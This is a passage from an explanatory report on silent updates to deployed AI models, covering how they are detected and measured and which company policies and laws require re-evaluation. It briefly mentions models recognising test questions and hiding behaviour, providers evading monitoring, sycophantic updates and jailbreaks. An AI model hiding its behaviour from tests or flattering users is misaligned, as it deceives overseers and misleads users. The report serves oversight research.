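The choice of baseline mattered here too. Kaplan compared the copies with one trained on correct advice to isolate the effect of the harmful answers, so his comparison leaves out any damage done by the correct advice. With reasoning off, the copy trained on correct advice refused harmful requests 31 percentage points less often than the unmodified Qwen. Kaplan had not planned this second comparison and treats it as exploratory, but measuring the total change since release requires comparing against the unmodified model.

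A single overall score could also have missed the drift. In a preliminary run covering seven dispositions, training on harmful answers alone lowered the combined score by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but the score for self-interest fell by about 18.

These results come from two small open models that Kaplan made worse on purpose. He did not test any closed model or any provider's update, and he trained most of the copies only once. The copies were separate versions made from the same original, so the table does not show the effect of successive updates. The questions looked like test questions, and a model that recognised them could defeat the method by hiding its behaviour. It is unknown whether reasoning hides drift as well in much larger models.

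### Measurements of real updates

No known study follows one commercial model through a series of its provider's real updates and measures the total change in its dispositions against a fixed baseline. Studies of commercial models over time usually compare a few dates or a series of named releases. Kirgis and colleagues, for example, had results for GPT-5 from only two dates. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) describes a study of 18 GPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, but that study estimated each named model's ability and did not look at changes made under one name.

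*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) comes closest to measuring cumulative change. It tracks answer length in 40 models that were supposed to stay the same, adjusting for differences in the prompts and in the models they were compared with. Length stayed stable in only eight. Answers from the snapshot `gpt-4-0125-preview` became about 4% shorter each month for six and a half months, or roughly 23% in total. Answers from a fixed snapshot of Claude 3 Opus became about 16% shorter in a little over five months.

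This does not show that OpenAI or Anthropic changed the weights. The steepest declines were in models whose weights are public, such as ChatGLM-6B, so the cause may be the way the models were run or a change in users' questions that the analysis did not fully remove. Shorter answers are also not necessarily less safe. But an old snapshot may not behave as it once did, so for anyone who needs a fixed baseline, storing its original replies is safer than relying on asking it the same questions again.

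## How outsiders detect and measure a change in a served model

People outside a company who suspect an unannounced update can try to detect whether the service answers differently in any way from before. They can also try to measure what changed, such as whether the model flatters users more or refuses less. Detection takes much less testing. A tester can do it by sending a one-letter prompt once an hour, whereas measuring a small shift in a tendency can take thousands of graded replies.

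Asking a model whether it has changed does not help outsiders detect or measure a change because, as Kaplan points out, the model's description of itself comes from the same weights that may have changed.

### Comparing two sets of answers

The earliest of the detection methods described here compares samples of text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used it in *Model Equality Testing* to check whether companies that host Meta's open Llama models were running the weights Meta had published. A tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference, then checks whether both sets of answers could have come from the same model. The reference can be a copy the tester runs if the model is open, or the same service at an earlier date if the model is closed and somebody saved the answers.

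The test gives a pair of answers to the same prompt one point for every position at which they contain the same token. The tester then calculates

D = (average score within the reference sample) + (average score within the service's sample) − 2 × (average score between the samples)

Suppose two answers from the reference match in 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service. If an answer from the reference and one from the service also match in 12 positions, D is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0, and there is no sign of a change. If they match in only 9, D is 6.

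Because a model's answers vary, D can be above zero by chance. The tester pools all the answers, splits them randomly into two groups, recalculates D, and repeats this many times. If the original D is larger than 95% of the shuffled values, the difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test typically detected altered models 77% of the time. The alterations included quantization and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama model on code and tested it on passages from Wikipedia. After 42 training steps, they could detect the change more than half the time. Training on one subject had altered the model's answers on another, so a tester does not need to guess what an update was about.

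In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 endpoints, each one company's service for one model. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights. At a 5% false-alarm rate, chance would account for only one or two. Some endpoints' answers were further from those of Meta's weights than a different model's would have been.

Later work found the test less dependable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that for smaller models the test detected quantization less than 20% of the time and usually about 5% of the time, which is no better than chance. The paper also found large distances between instances of the same model, even at a reputable provider, and attributed them to differences in the software that runs the model. A positive result may therefore mean only that two companies use different software.

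### Tracking log-probabilities

Comparing whole answers continuously is also expensive. The DailyBench project ran a set of benchmark questions on five models four times a day, for $5 a day, and stopped after 40 days. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found a way to get more information from a much shorter answer.

Before a model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. A probability of 0.5, for example, has a log-probability of −0.69. Outsiders can use these numbers to detect a small change in the model even when the text stays the same.

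The method has five steps:

1. Send the letter "x" and request one token of output, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. Services that offer them return between 5 and 20.
2. Repeat the request several times to build a baseline, and do the same again at a later date.
3. If a token is missing from one reply's list, give it the lowest value in that list, since its true value cannot be higher.
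4. Average each token's log-probability within each sample. Then calculate *S*, the average size of the differences between the two samples.
5. Shuffle the replies between the samples many times to see how often chance alone produces an *S* this large.

If token *i* has an average of *aᵢ* in the baseline and *bᵢ* later, and there are *n* tokens, then

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

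In an invented example with three tokens, the baseline averages are −0.50, −1.20 and −2.60, and the later ones are −0.56, −1.10 and −2.58. The absolute differences are 0.06, 0.10 and 0.02, so *S* is 0.06. If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles give a value that large, the model has probably changed.

The shuffling is necessary because identical requests do not return identical log-probabilities. The values depend slightly on which other requests the server is processing at the same time and on which chip handles the request. In August 2025, GPT-4.1's log-probabilities for "x" fluctuated for two weeks around steady averages. A tester who expected exact equality would have raised constant false alarms. Shuffling shows how large a difference this ordinary fluctuation can produce.

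Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to find out how small a change they could detect. It makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them, each at several strengths. For fine-tuning, they chose ordinary conversations with GPT-4 because these resemble what such models already produce, so training on them should be hard to notice. They applied the benchmark to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights.

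Each method's score is its AUC, the probability that the method gives a higher value to samples from two different models than to two samples from the same model. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
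| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so it is uncertain whether log-probability tracking is more accurate overall. It is far cheaper, but the $0.14 a year covers only one request an hour at the GPT-4.1 prices used in the paper, and a test needs more than one reply. Collecting ten new replies every hour, the number in each benchmark sample, would cost about $1.40 a year.

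Chauvin and colleagues report that the method can detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example. Any update a provider releases is likely to involve far more training. But every method in the benchmark struggled to detect LoRA, a less resource-intensive kind of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the network. In the smallest model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

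They then monitored 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three of the changes affected models with public weights, whose users might have expected them to stay the same. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. One of those two, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly.

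The live monitoring was much less sensitive than the laboratory tests. To avoid false alarms, the researchers reported a change only if *S* exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An *S* of 1.0 means that the listed tokens typically became about 2.7 times more or less likely, so this rule would miss many small updates. The monitoring also compared each day's replies with the previous day's. It might therefore never have detected a provider moving users to a new version gradually over several weeks, just as a step-by-step safety test can miss a series of small declines.

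Monitoring of 19 OpenAI endpoints for a combined 6.9 years detected no changes. This is some evidence that OpenAI's API models stay fixed, but it is also consistent with as many as 0.4 large changes per endpoint per year. It does not conflict with OpenAI's record of frequent updates, because most of those concerned ChatGPT.

### Detecting a change from text alone

Log-probability tracking works only where the provider returns log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, 23% of the 710 endpoints that responded returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method that needs only the output text.

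It relies on temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of the next token. If two tokens have scores that differ by *d*, the higher-scoring one is e^(d/T) times as likely as the other at temperature *T*. If *d* is 0.01, the higher-scoring token is only 1.01 times as likely at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.001, it is about 22,000 times as likely, so the model practically always chooses it.

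For most prompts, one token is much more likely than the rest, so at a low temperature the model gives the same answer before and after a small change. But if two tokens are tied as the most likely, the model sometimes outputs one and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change in its weights can make it choose the same one every time. Chauvin and colleagues call such prompts border inputs. They prove that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal of a small change disappears for ordinary prompts, but for border inputs it grows without limit for almost all changes.

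Exact ties should almost never occur, but in practice many do. The researchers attribute them to rounding inside the computer and to the same fluctuations that affect log-probabilities. A tester can find border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that get more than one answer. The tester then samples each one 50 times to learn the normal mix of answers.

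Each later check collects three answers to each of five border inputs. If a border input normally produces two tokens equally often, its three answers will all match a quarter of the time by chance. Using five inputs makes the test much stronger because, assuming they are independent, this will happen for all five only about once in 1,000 checks.

On an extended TinyChange benchmark with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. Model equality testing, also run at temperature zero, reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year. For a single step of fine-tuning, B3IT's AUC was 0.87. That is impressive for so small a change, but an unchanged model would still get a higher detection score than the changed one in 13% of comparisons.

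The researchers also checked 53 live endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One was explained in the changelog of the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a newer and larger one on 29 January 2026. Two other changes involved a DeepSeek model that Together AI had redirected six days earlier, so the companies concerned may have made a similar switch. The other five remain unexplained.

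Eight changes in 23 days is a faster rate than the earlier study found. But the two studies used different endpoints and different rules for counting a change, so they do not show that providers now change their models more often.

### What an alarm leaves open

A detector can estimate when a model changed but not how important the change was. In the first study, one suspected change came from an endpoint that started returning different tokens with the same probabilities as before, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer. A detector would presumably flag both a model trained on harmful medical advice and one trained on correct advice, and *S* would not show which was which.

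The cause of a change is also uncertain, because new weights, a new system prompt and new chips can all shift the output. Chauvin and colleagues treat these causes alike because any of them can affect a customer's software or a researcher's results. But the cause matters a great deal in deciding whether a change counts as a scaling step, since new weights may bring new capabilities and new chips normally would not.

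Infrastructure problems alone can seriously degrade a model's answers. In 2025, three bugs at Anthropic did this to Claude without any change to the API. At the peak, routing errors affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and the bugs went undetected for weeks. A provider may also not know what it is serving. That year, xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt on three occasions. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. In such cases, detection by outsiders could help the company as well as its customers.

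Testers can also mistake ordinary randomness for an update. Chishti and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write a database function on two consecutive days. The code passed every test on the first day but failed a test for safe encoding on the second, which they took as a sign of a silent infrastructure change. They ran each prompt only three to five times. If the model's true success rate was 80% on both days, it would succeed in all five runs on the first day and fail at least one of five on the second 22% of the time.

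Detectors would miss some changes. The hidden safeguard that Anthropic first planned for Claude Fable 5 applied only to requests about frontier AI development, so sending the letter "x" would not have triggered it. A provider could also recognise the monitoring requests and answer them from a stored copy, although this would risk its reputation.

Apart from contract terms that restrict testing, technical limits on access can also hinder monitoring. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring users who accessed GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter to request at least 16 tokens of output, which blocked the cheapest form of monitoring there. B3IT could not test two endpoints because they hid the model's reasoning, which contains the first token. All of these studies monitored APIs, so their results do not show how often consumer chatbots changed.

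People can use a detector to decide when to look more closely. Abraham and Bucknall describe such methods as complementary to their own study of what companies disclose. If a detector finds a change and the provider's log has an entry for the same day, as with Together AI, users have an explanation. If there is no entry, somebody has to measure what changed.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known attempt to measure a change is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same tasks. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

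The result was widely shared as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed this in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, arguing that both versions were guessing and only the preferred guess had changed. All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. When they tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version almost always called them prime, while the June version almost always called them composite.

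The revised version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* added 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy now fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, a much smaller drop that left the June version at roughly the level of a coin toss. The researchers also ran the test without asking the model to think step by step, and added a task of counting "happy" numbers, which are defined by a simple calculation on their digits. These are GPT-4's accuracy rates:

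| Task | Instruction | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite | Think step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Prime or composite | Answer only | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Counting happy numbers | Think step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Counting happy numbers | Answer only | 27.0% | 32.0% |

The June version mostly did not follow the instruction to think step by step. On the prime-number task, its average answer was 4 characters long, compared with 638 in March. When neither version reasoned, the accuracy gap on prime numbers shrank from 33 points to 9, and the June version did slightly better on happy numbers. Most of the fall therefore came from a change in how the model responded to that instruction. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's main point that a change in behaviour is not the same as a loss of capability.

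Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that both versions were equally bad goes too far, because the result depends on which composite numbers are tested. They used only products of two primes with no factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as checking the last digit. About 95% of composite numbers in their range have a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so most were easy, and the March version could reject 16,450 because it is even and 9,175 because it is divisible by 5. The March version therefore had an advantage on ordinary numbers, even if it only appeared to carry out the longer calculations.

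The coding result has a similar explanation. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. A programmer copying the code by hand would hardly notice, but software that ran the answers automatically would fail. The model could still do the job with a rewritten prompt, but Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such changes can hurt users as much as a loss of capability would.

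Chen and colleagues also measured GPT-4's disposition to answer sensitive questions. It directly answered 21% of 100 such questions in March and 5% in June. With a popular jailbreak added, it answered 78% in March and 31% in June. By this measure the June version was safer, which fits poorly with the claim that the model was in general decline.

Chen and colleagues compared two snapshots that OpenAI offered separately under their dates. Their results show how much a model can change in three months, but not that OpenAI changed either snapshot. Writers nevertheless often cite the study as evidence of silent updates, and Chishti and colleagues say the fall in working code happened "without any version change".

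The study measured how often the same version gave a different answer when asked again, a precaution that many later studies lack. According to Kaplan, its 2024 edition reports rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. On the happy-number task, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers changed between March and June, far more than repetition alone would explain.

### GPT-5 in August and October 2025

Kirgis and colleagues' comparison of GPT-5 is closer to a test of a same-name update. They tested `gpt-5-chat-latest`, an alias that, according to OpenAI, pointed to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT was using. In August 2025, the model showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive behaviour, such as disagreeing with the user or suggesting outside help, in conversations with a simulated user. By early October, it showed more positive behaviour than negative.

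Kirgis and colleagues ran only one of the two tests themselves. The August figures come from SpiralBench, a benchmark by Sam Paech, a co-author of the paper. A difference in how the two teams ran their tests could therefore look like a change in GPT-5.

Several parts of the set-up were the same in August and October. Kirgis and colleagues used 14 of SpiralBench's 30 opening messages in October and kept only the August results for those 14. Conversations lasted 20 turns both times, and GPT-5 graded both sets in the published comparison. Kaplan argues that an AI grader's biases, if consistent, largely cancel out in a before-and-after comparison, unless the whole change is of a kind the grader misses.

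The best evidence against a difference in set-up is that GPT-4o, which both teams also tested through the API, scored about the same in August and October. If the October team had used a stricter grader or a less suggestible simulated user, GPT-4o's scores would probably have changed too.

This check is useful but imperfect, because the simulated user may also have changed between the two dates. It was Kimi K2, an open model that the October team reached through OpenRouter, and Chauvin and colleagues found most of their suspected changes in hosted open models. In October, GPT-4o scored 12.7 per turn for negative behaviour and only 0.29 for positive behaviour. A model that goes along with almost anything might do the same with a slightly different simulated user, whereas GPT-5 might react to the difference.

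The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction. When research assistants graded the October conversations, GPT-5 scored 5.05 for positive behaviour and 1.95 for negative, a ratio of about 2.6 to 1. The automatic grader gave a ratio of ten to one. The standard errors for the research assistants' scores were 0.80 and 0.65, so the higher positive score is unlikely to be due to chance. Research assistants did not grade the August conversations, so there is no human estimate of the change.

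Kaplan's criticism that studies of deployed models don't state how small a change they could have detected applies here too. A null test like Kaplan's would have strengthened the result. But a swing this large, in one model and not the other, is hard to attribute to noise or to set-up alone. GPT-5 very probably changed between August and October, and OpenAI's logged update of 3 October is a plausible reason.

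Kirgis and colleagues conclude that such changes make safety testing "practically for naught", because the model people use the next day may differ from the one tested. Their own results are less bleak, since GPT-4o stayed about the same for two months and GPT-5 changed for the better. Tests remain informative if they are dated and repeated, but the comparison shows that the August result can't be used to describe GPT-5 in October.

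### User complaints as evidence

Users often notice a change, or believe they do, before researchers measure it. By the summer of 2023, many were convinced that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse to save money, although the company denied it. The paper on prime numbers seemed to prove them right, but Zaharia, a co-author, confirmed that it did not claim the degradation was intentional.

People can become less satisfied with a model that has not changed. Willison, in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, thought it more likely that users were noticing more of GPT-4's flaws after the novelty wore off. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that changes in the model's behaviour might also have broken people's established prompts. Users might then mistake a change in behaviour for a loss of ability.

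The number of complaints means little by itself when a service is very large. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. If one in 100,000 complained in an ordinary week that it had got worse, there would be 8,000 complaints without any update. A sudden rise is more informative, especially if people describe the same fault and post the conversations. Users responded this way to the GPT-4o update of April 2025, and their complaints exposed a problem that OpenAI's formal tests had missed.

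Complaints are also a biased sample of what goes wrong. Users notice a change in tone, a broken format or a slower answer. They are much less likely to notice that a model now helps with one more in every hundred dangerous requests, and the people who benefit from that have no reason to report it. Flattery is especially hard to detect through complaints because many of the people it affects enjoy it, as OpenAI's A/B tests of the April update suggested. Users complained about that update because its flattery was absurd enough to mock, and they might have praised a subtler version.

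A user's complaint is most useful as a reason to run a test. A user who saved an old prompt, the original answer and the date gives a researcher something to check. Without the old answer, even a correct complaint may be impossible to confirm once the provider has replaced the model.

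## When company policies and laws require a new evaluation

Only the developer can test a changed model before its release, and a re-evaluation trigger is a rule for when it must. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish such rules in a safety framework, a policy on catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. The EU, California and New York have written others into law or official guidance. Most of the rules apply when a model becomes more capable, so few would apply to an update that only made it more flattering.

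### Four kinds of trigger

A trigger can depend on the computing power used, the time elapsed, the capability observed, or the developer's judgement that a change is substantial.

| Kind | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | A third of the original training compute (EU guidelines, for outside firms that modify a model) | A cheap training run with a large effect |
| Time | Every three months (Anthropic, 2023) | A harmful change, until the next date comes round |
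| Capability | A gain worth four times the effective compute (Anthropic, 2023 to early 2026) | A change in disposition |
| Judgement | A substantially modified model (California) | Any change the developer considers minor |

Raw compute is easy to count but is a poor measure of how much post-training improves a model. If each update used 1% of the original training compute, a developer would have to release 300 of them to quadruple the total. Yet many of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed used less than 1% and improved the model as much as training it with several times the original compute would have.

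A time trigger requires no measurement, but it treats six months with few changes the same as six months with many. A capability trigger requires the developer to run some tests to find out whether a new evaluation is due. A judgement trigger can cover any change, including one nobody foresaw when writing the rule, but the company that wants to release the update usually makes the judgement.

Some rules require a new test, while others require a new report, which a developer may be able to base largely on tests it has already run.

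### Anthropic's fourfold rule

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to evaluate its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute. It also promised to evaluate them every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as computing power, much as the compute-equivalent gain does.

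In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive ones and better methods. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) says that it had finished its latest round three days late, and that the delay had led to better elicitation (getting a model to show what it can do). Some of its earlier evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering or taking the best of several attempts.

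The company also dropped a requirement for a sixfold buffer between its models and a dangerous level of capability. It said evaluation science was not yet good enough to predict how large such a buffer should be.

A thorough test twice a year may well be more useful than a rushed one every quarter, if the model does not change too much in between. Epoch AI guesses that software progress is about tenfold a year. At that rate, progress over six months is a factor of about 3.2, a little less than Anthropic's fourfold trigger, and over three months about 1.8. But the guess is very uncertain, and its range puts the six-month figure anywhere from 1.4 to 7. It also includes advances in pre-training, so it probably overstates how much a single deployed model improves.

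Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force from that May, shows how the rule worked in practice. Anthropic first made a preliminary assessment of a new or existing model to decide whether it was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

- The model did better on automated tests in risky domains, by an amount worth at least four times the effective compute.
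- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

Anthropic measured the second condition in calendar time because it had no metric for the effect of such improvements. If a model met neither condition, "no further testing [was] necessary", but the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could still order a comprehensive assessment.

Under this rule, Anthropic sensibly compared each model with the last one it had assessed comprehensively, so small gains accumulated until they reached the limit. If each update were worth a factor of 1.4, four updates would multiply to 3.8, and a fifth would bring the total to 5.4 and require a comprehensive assessment.

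The comprehensive assessment measured capability. Anthropic had to assume that attackers might jailbreak or steal the model, so it tested versions without the safety training that makes a model refuse. An update that weakened refusals would therefore have made little difference to the results. A separate assessment of safeguards covered such changes. It applied to models that needed stronger protection, and Anthropic had to renew it at least once a year.

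### Risk Reports since February 2026

Version 3 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the fourfold rule and the six-month rule. Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement that fixed capability levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so those tests could no longer support a strong argument that the risk was low, though they did not prove that it was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

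Anthropic has replaced the old triggers with a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The report covers every model the company has publicly deployed and some it uses only internally. It presents the evidence on each model's capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. Anthropic may analyse similar models together. The policy does not require a new test after a particular amount of change, so its triggers now determine when the company must publish an analysis.

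Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers dispositions. Much of it is a structured argument about misalignment, with separate claims about the harm to expect from faults the company knows of and from those it may have missed. One limitation it lists is that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It requires an analysis between Risk Reports, called an off-cycle update, when Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than "all models for which we have publicly analyzed risks" from chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment or automated research. The earlier analysis may be in a Risk Report, a system card or another public document.

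The wording was different in February, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* compared the new model with those "covered in the most recent Risk Report". The present wording probably dates from version 3.3, of 26 May. According to Anthropic's log, that version refined the approach to off-cycle updates, and the log lists no later change to that approach.

The difference matters when several releases come close together. Suppose that "significantly" means at least twice as capable on some scale (Anthropic gives no number). Anthropic covers model A in a Risk Report, then releases model B, which is 1.8 times as capable, and analyses its risks in a system card. It then releases model C, which is 1.8 times as capable as B and so about 3.2 times as capable as A. The February text would require an analysis of C because the baseline is still A, but the current text would not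 because the baseline has moved to B.

Anthropic has a reasonable case for the new wording. If the system card for B analysed the risks well, comparing C with A would only repeat that work. But the baseline now moves forward with each published analysis, so a series of small changes can add up to a large one without triggering the rule. The periodic report reduces this risk because it has to cover C regardless of what the off-cycle rule requires.

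That limit is about seven months. Since July, a Risk Report has described Anthropic's models as of a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic changed a model the day after that date and published its next report six months after the last, nearly seven months could pass before a report had to account for the change. Anthropic said the coverage date would make it easier to be thorough, because staff would no longer have to add very recent events at short notice.

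Changes to safeguards follow a looser rule. Anthropic promises either to keep its practice in line with its last Risk Report or to track and report noteworthy deviations, generally in the next report. If it made a safety classifier less strict, the public might not learn of it until months later. Anthropic also says it should try hard to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk.

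Anthropic's policy has a separate rule for models that only its own staff use. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model could pose misalignment or automated-research risks significantly greater than those it has already analysed publicly. Because the rule depends on risk and not on capability alone, a change in the model's disposition could trigger it. But the policy sets no deadline for making the determination.

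Outside checks on these judgements are limited. Anthropic must obtain a full external review only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, calls the first condition a very high bar. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review.

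Some critics objected more to the loss of the old commitments than to the reports that replaced them. In a LessWrong discussion of *responsible scaling policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying that the old policy was an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that version 3 abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if Anthropic cannot give enough assurance about risk. Outsiders also no longer have a published number from Anthropic that they could use to argue that an updated model is overdue for a new test.

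### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other two companies also began with numerical thresholds. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI planned to evaluate its models whenever effective compute more than doubled or it made a major algorithmic breakthrough. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

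OpenAI replaced its number with a list of cases in April 2025. Under that version, it carries out the framework's process for:

- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company
- an agent system that represents a substantial increase in the frontier of capability, even if only its own staff use it
- a significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, if the existing reports on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply
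- an incremental update or distilled model with an unexpectedly significant increase in capability

The last item directly covers same-name updates, but it applies only after OpenAI finds the increase. A company can hardly plan a full evaluation for an increase that happens "unexpectedly," so it needs a routine test of every update to detect one. In April 2025, OpenAI said it had built a growing set of automated evaluations to keep up with more frequent model improvements, and that experts would also run deeper tests.

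The framework also covers only certain kinds of danger. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It had removed persuasion, which it said it would handle through the Model Spec and its usage policies. Nine days after publishing this version, OpenAI began rolling out the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. Nothing known about that update suggests an unexpectedly large increase in capability in any of the three areas, so OpenAI could release it without violating the framework. OpenAI later promised to treat personality and deception as reasons to block a launch, but it made that promise as part of its general launch process, not the framework.

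Under the September 2025 version of its policy, Google DeepMind assesses the risks of a new frontier model before its first external release. It repeats the assessment for a later version of the model if that version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. This requirement applies until Google retires the model or releases a more capable one.

The company links its tests to critical capability levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. It sets an alert threshold below each level, so that the tests should give warning before a model reaches it. The September version added a level for harmful manipulation, which a model reaches if it is powerful enough for someone to use it to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes settings. A model that had only become more likely to agree with its users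 would not reach this level.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, who must evaluate the models and reduce the risks. The law presumes systemic risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ operations. Two documents from July 2025, the European Commission's guidelines and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, explain how these duties apply to a model that changes. Independent experts drafted the code, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act.

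Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life cycle begins with its large pre-training run. Anything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after putting it on the market, is part of the same life cycle. A provider's own post-training update therefore does not create a new model, however much compute it uses.

The one-third threshold applies to companies other than the original developer. If an outside company modifies a model using more than a third of the original training compute, the Commission regards that company as the provider of a new model, with duties of its own. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the outside company would have to use more than 10²⁶. If the outside company cannot determine or estimate the original figure, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic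 risk.

Under the guidelines, a provider's existing duties continue to apply after it updates a model, because the updated model is still the same model. These duties include keeping the technical documentation up to date. However, the guidelines do not specify when an update by the provider requires a new evaluation.

The Code of Practice comes closer to supplying one. Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a company that has signed the safety chapter does a full risk assessment and sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been materially undermined. The Code's examples include a material change in the model's capabilities through further post-training, access to additional tools or more computing time per response.

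The timing is unusually strict. If the company caused the change deliberately, it must finish the updated report and the full risk assessment behind it before making the changed model available. Under Anthropic's policy, much of the reporting can follow the release.

Signatories also agree to run lighter evaluations at trigger points they choose, which may be based on time, compute, stage of development, or the model's tools and access. They also agree to send an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip the report if the model has not changed since the last one, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if they can show that it is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model they have already assessed.

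A change in how a model tends to behave can count under the Code, which lists a model's propensities among the possible sources of systemic risk, but only if the change is relevant to a risk to society at large. A company could argue that increased flattery, though a serious fault, does not undermine its justification, and the Code gives no numerical threshold that would settle the dispute.

### California and New York

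California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must include basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. A developer can instead publish this information in a system card.

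The statute does not define "substantially modified". A large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it determines when a modification is big enough to require a new report, and it must follow that framework. The developer therefore has a good deal of freedom in choosing its criterion but much less in applying it. For example, if its framework set the threshold at a fivefold gain in effective compute, a sixfold gain would require a new report.

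SB 53 adds up the compute used in small updates only to determine whether the law covers a model. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A model that began at 9 × 10²⁵ operations would cross this threshold after 21 updates of 5 × 10²³ operations each. The law sets no further compute threshold above it.

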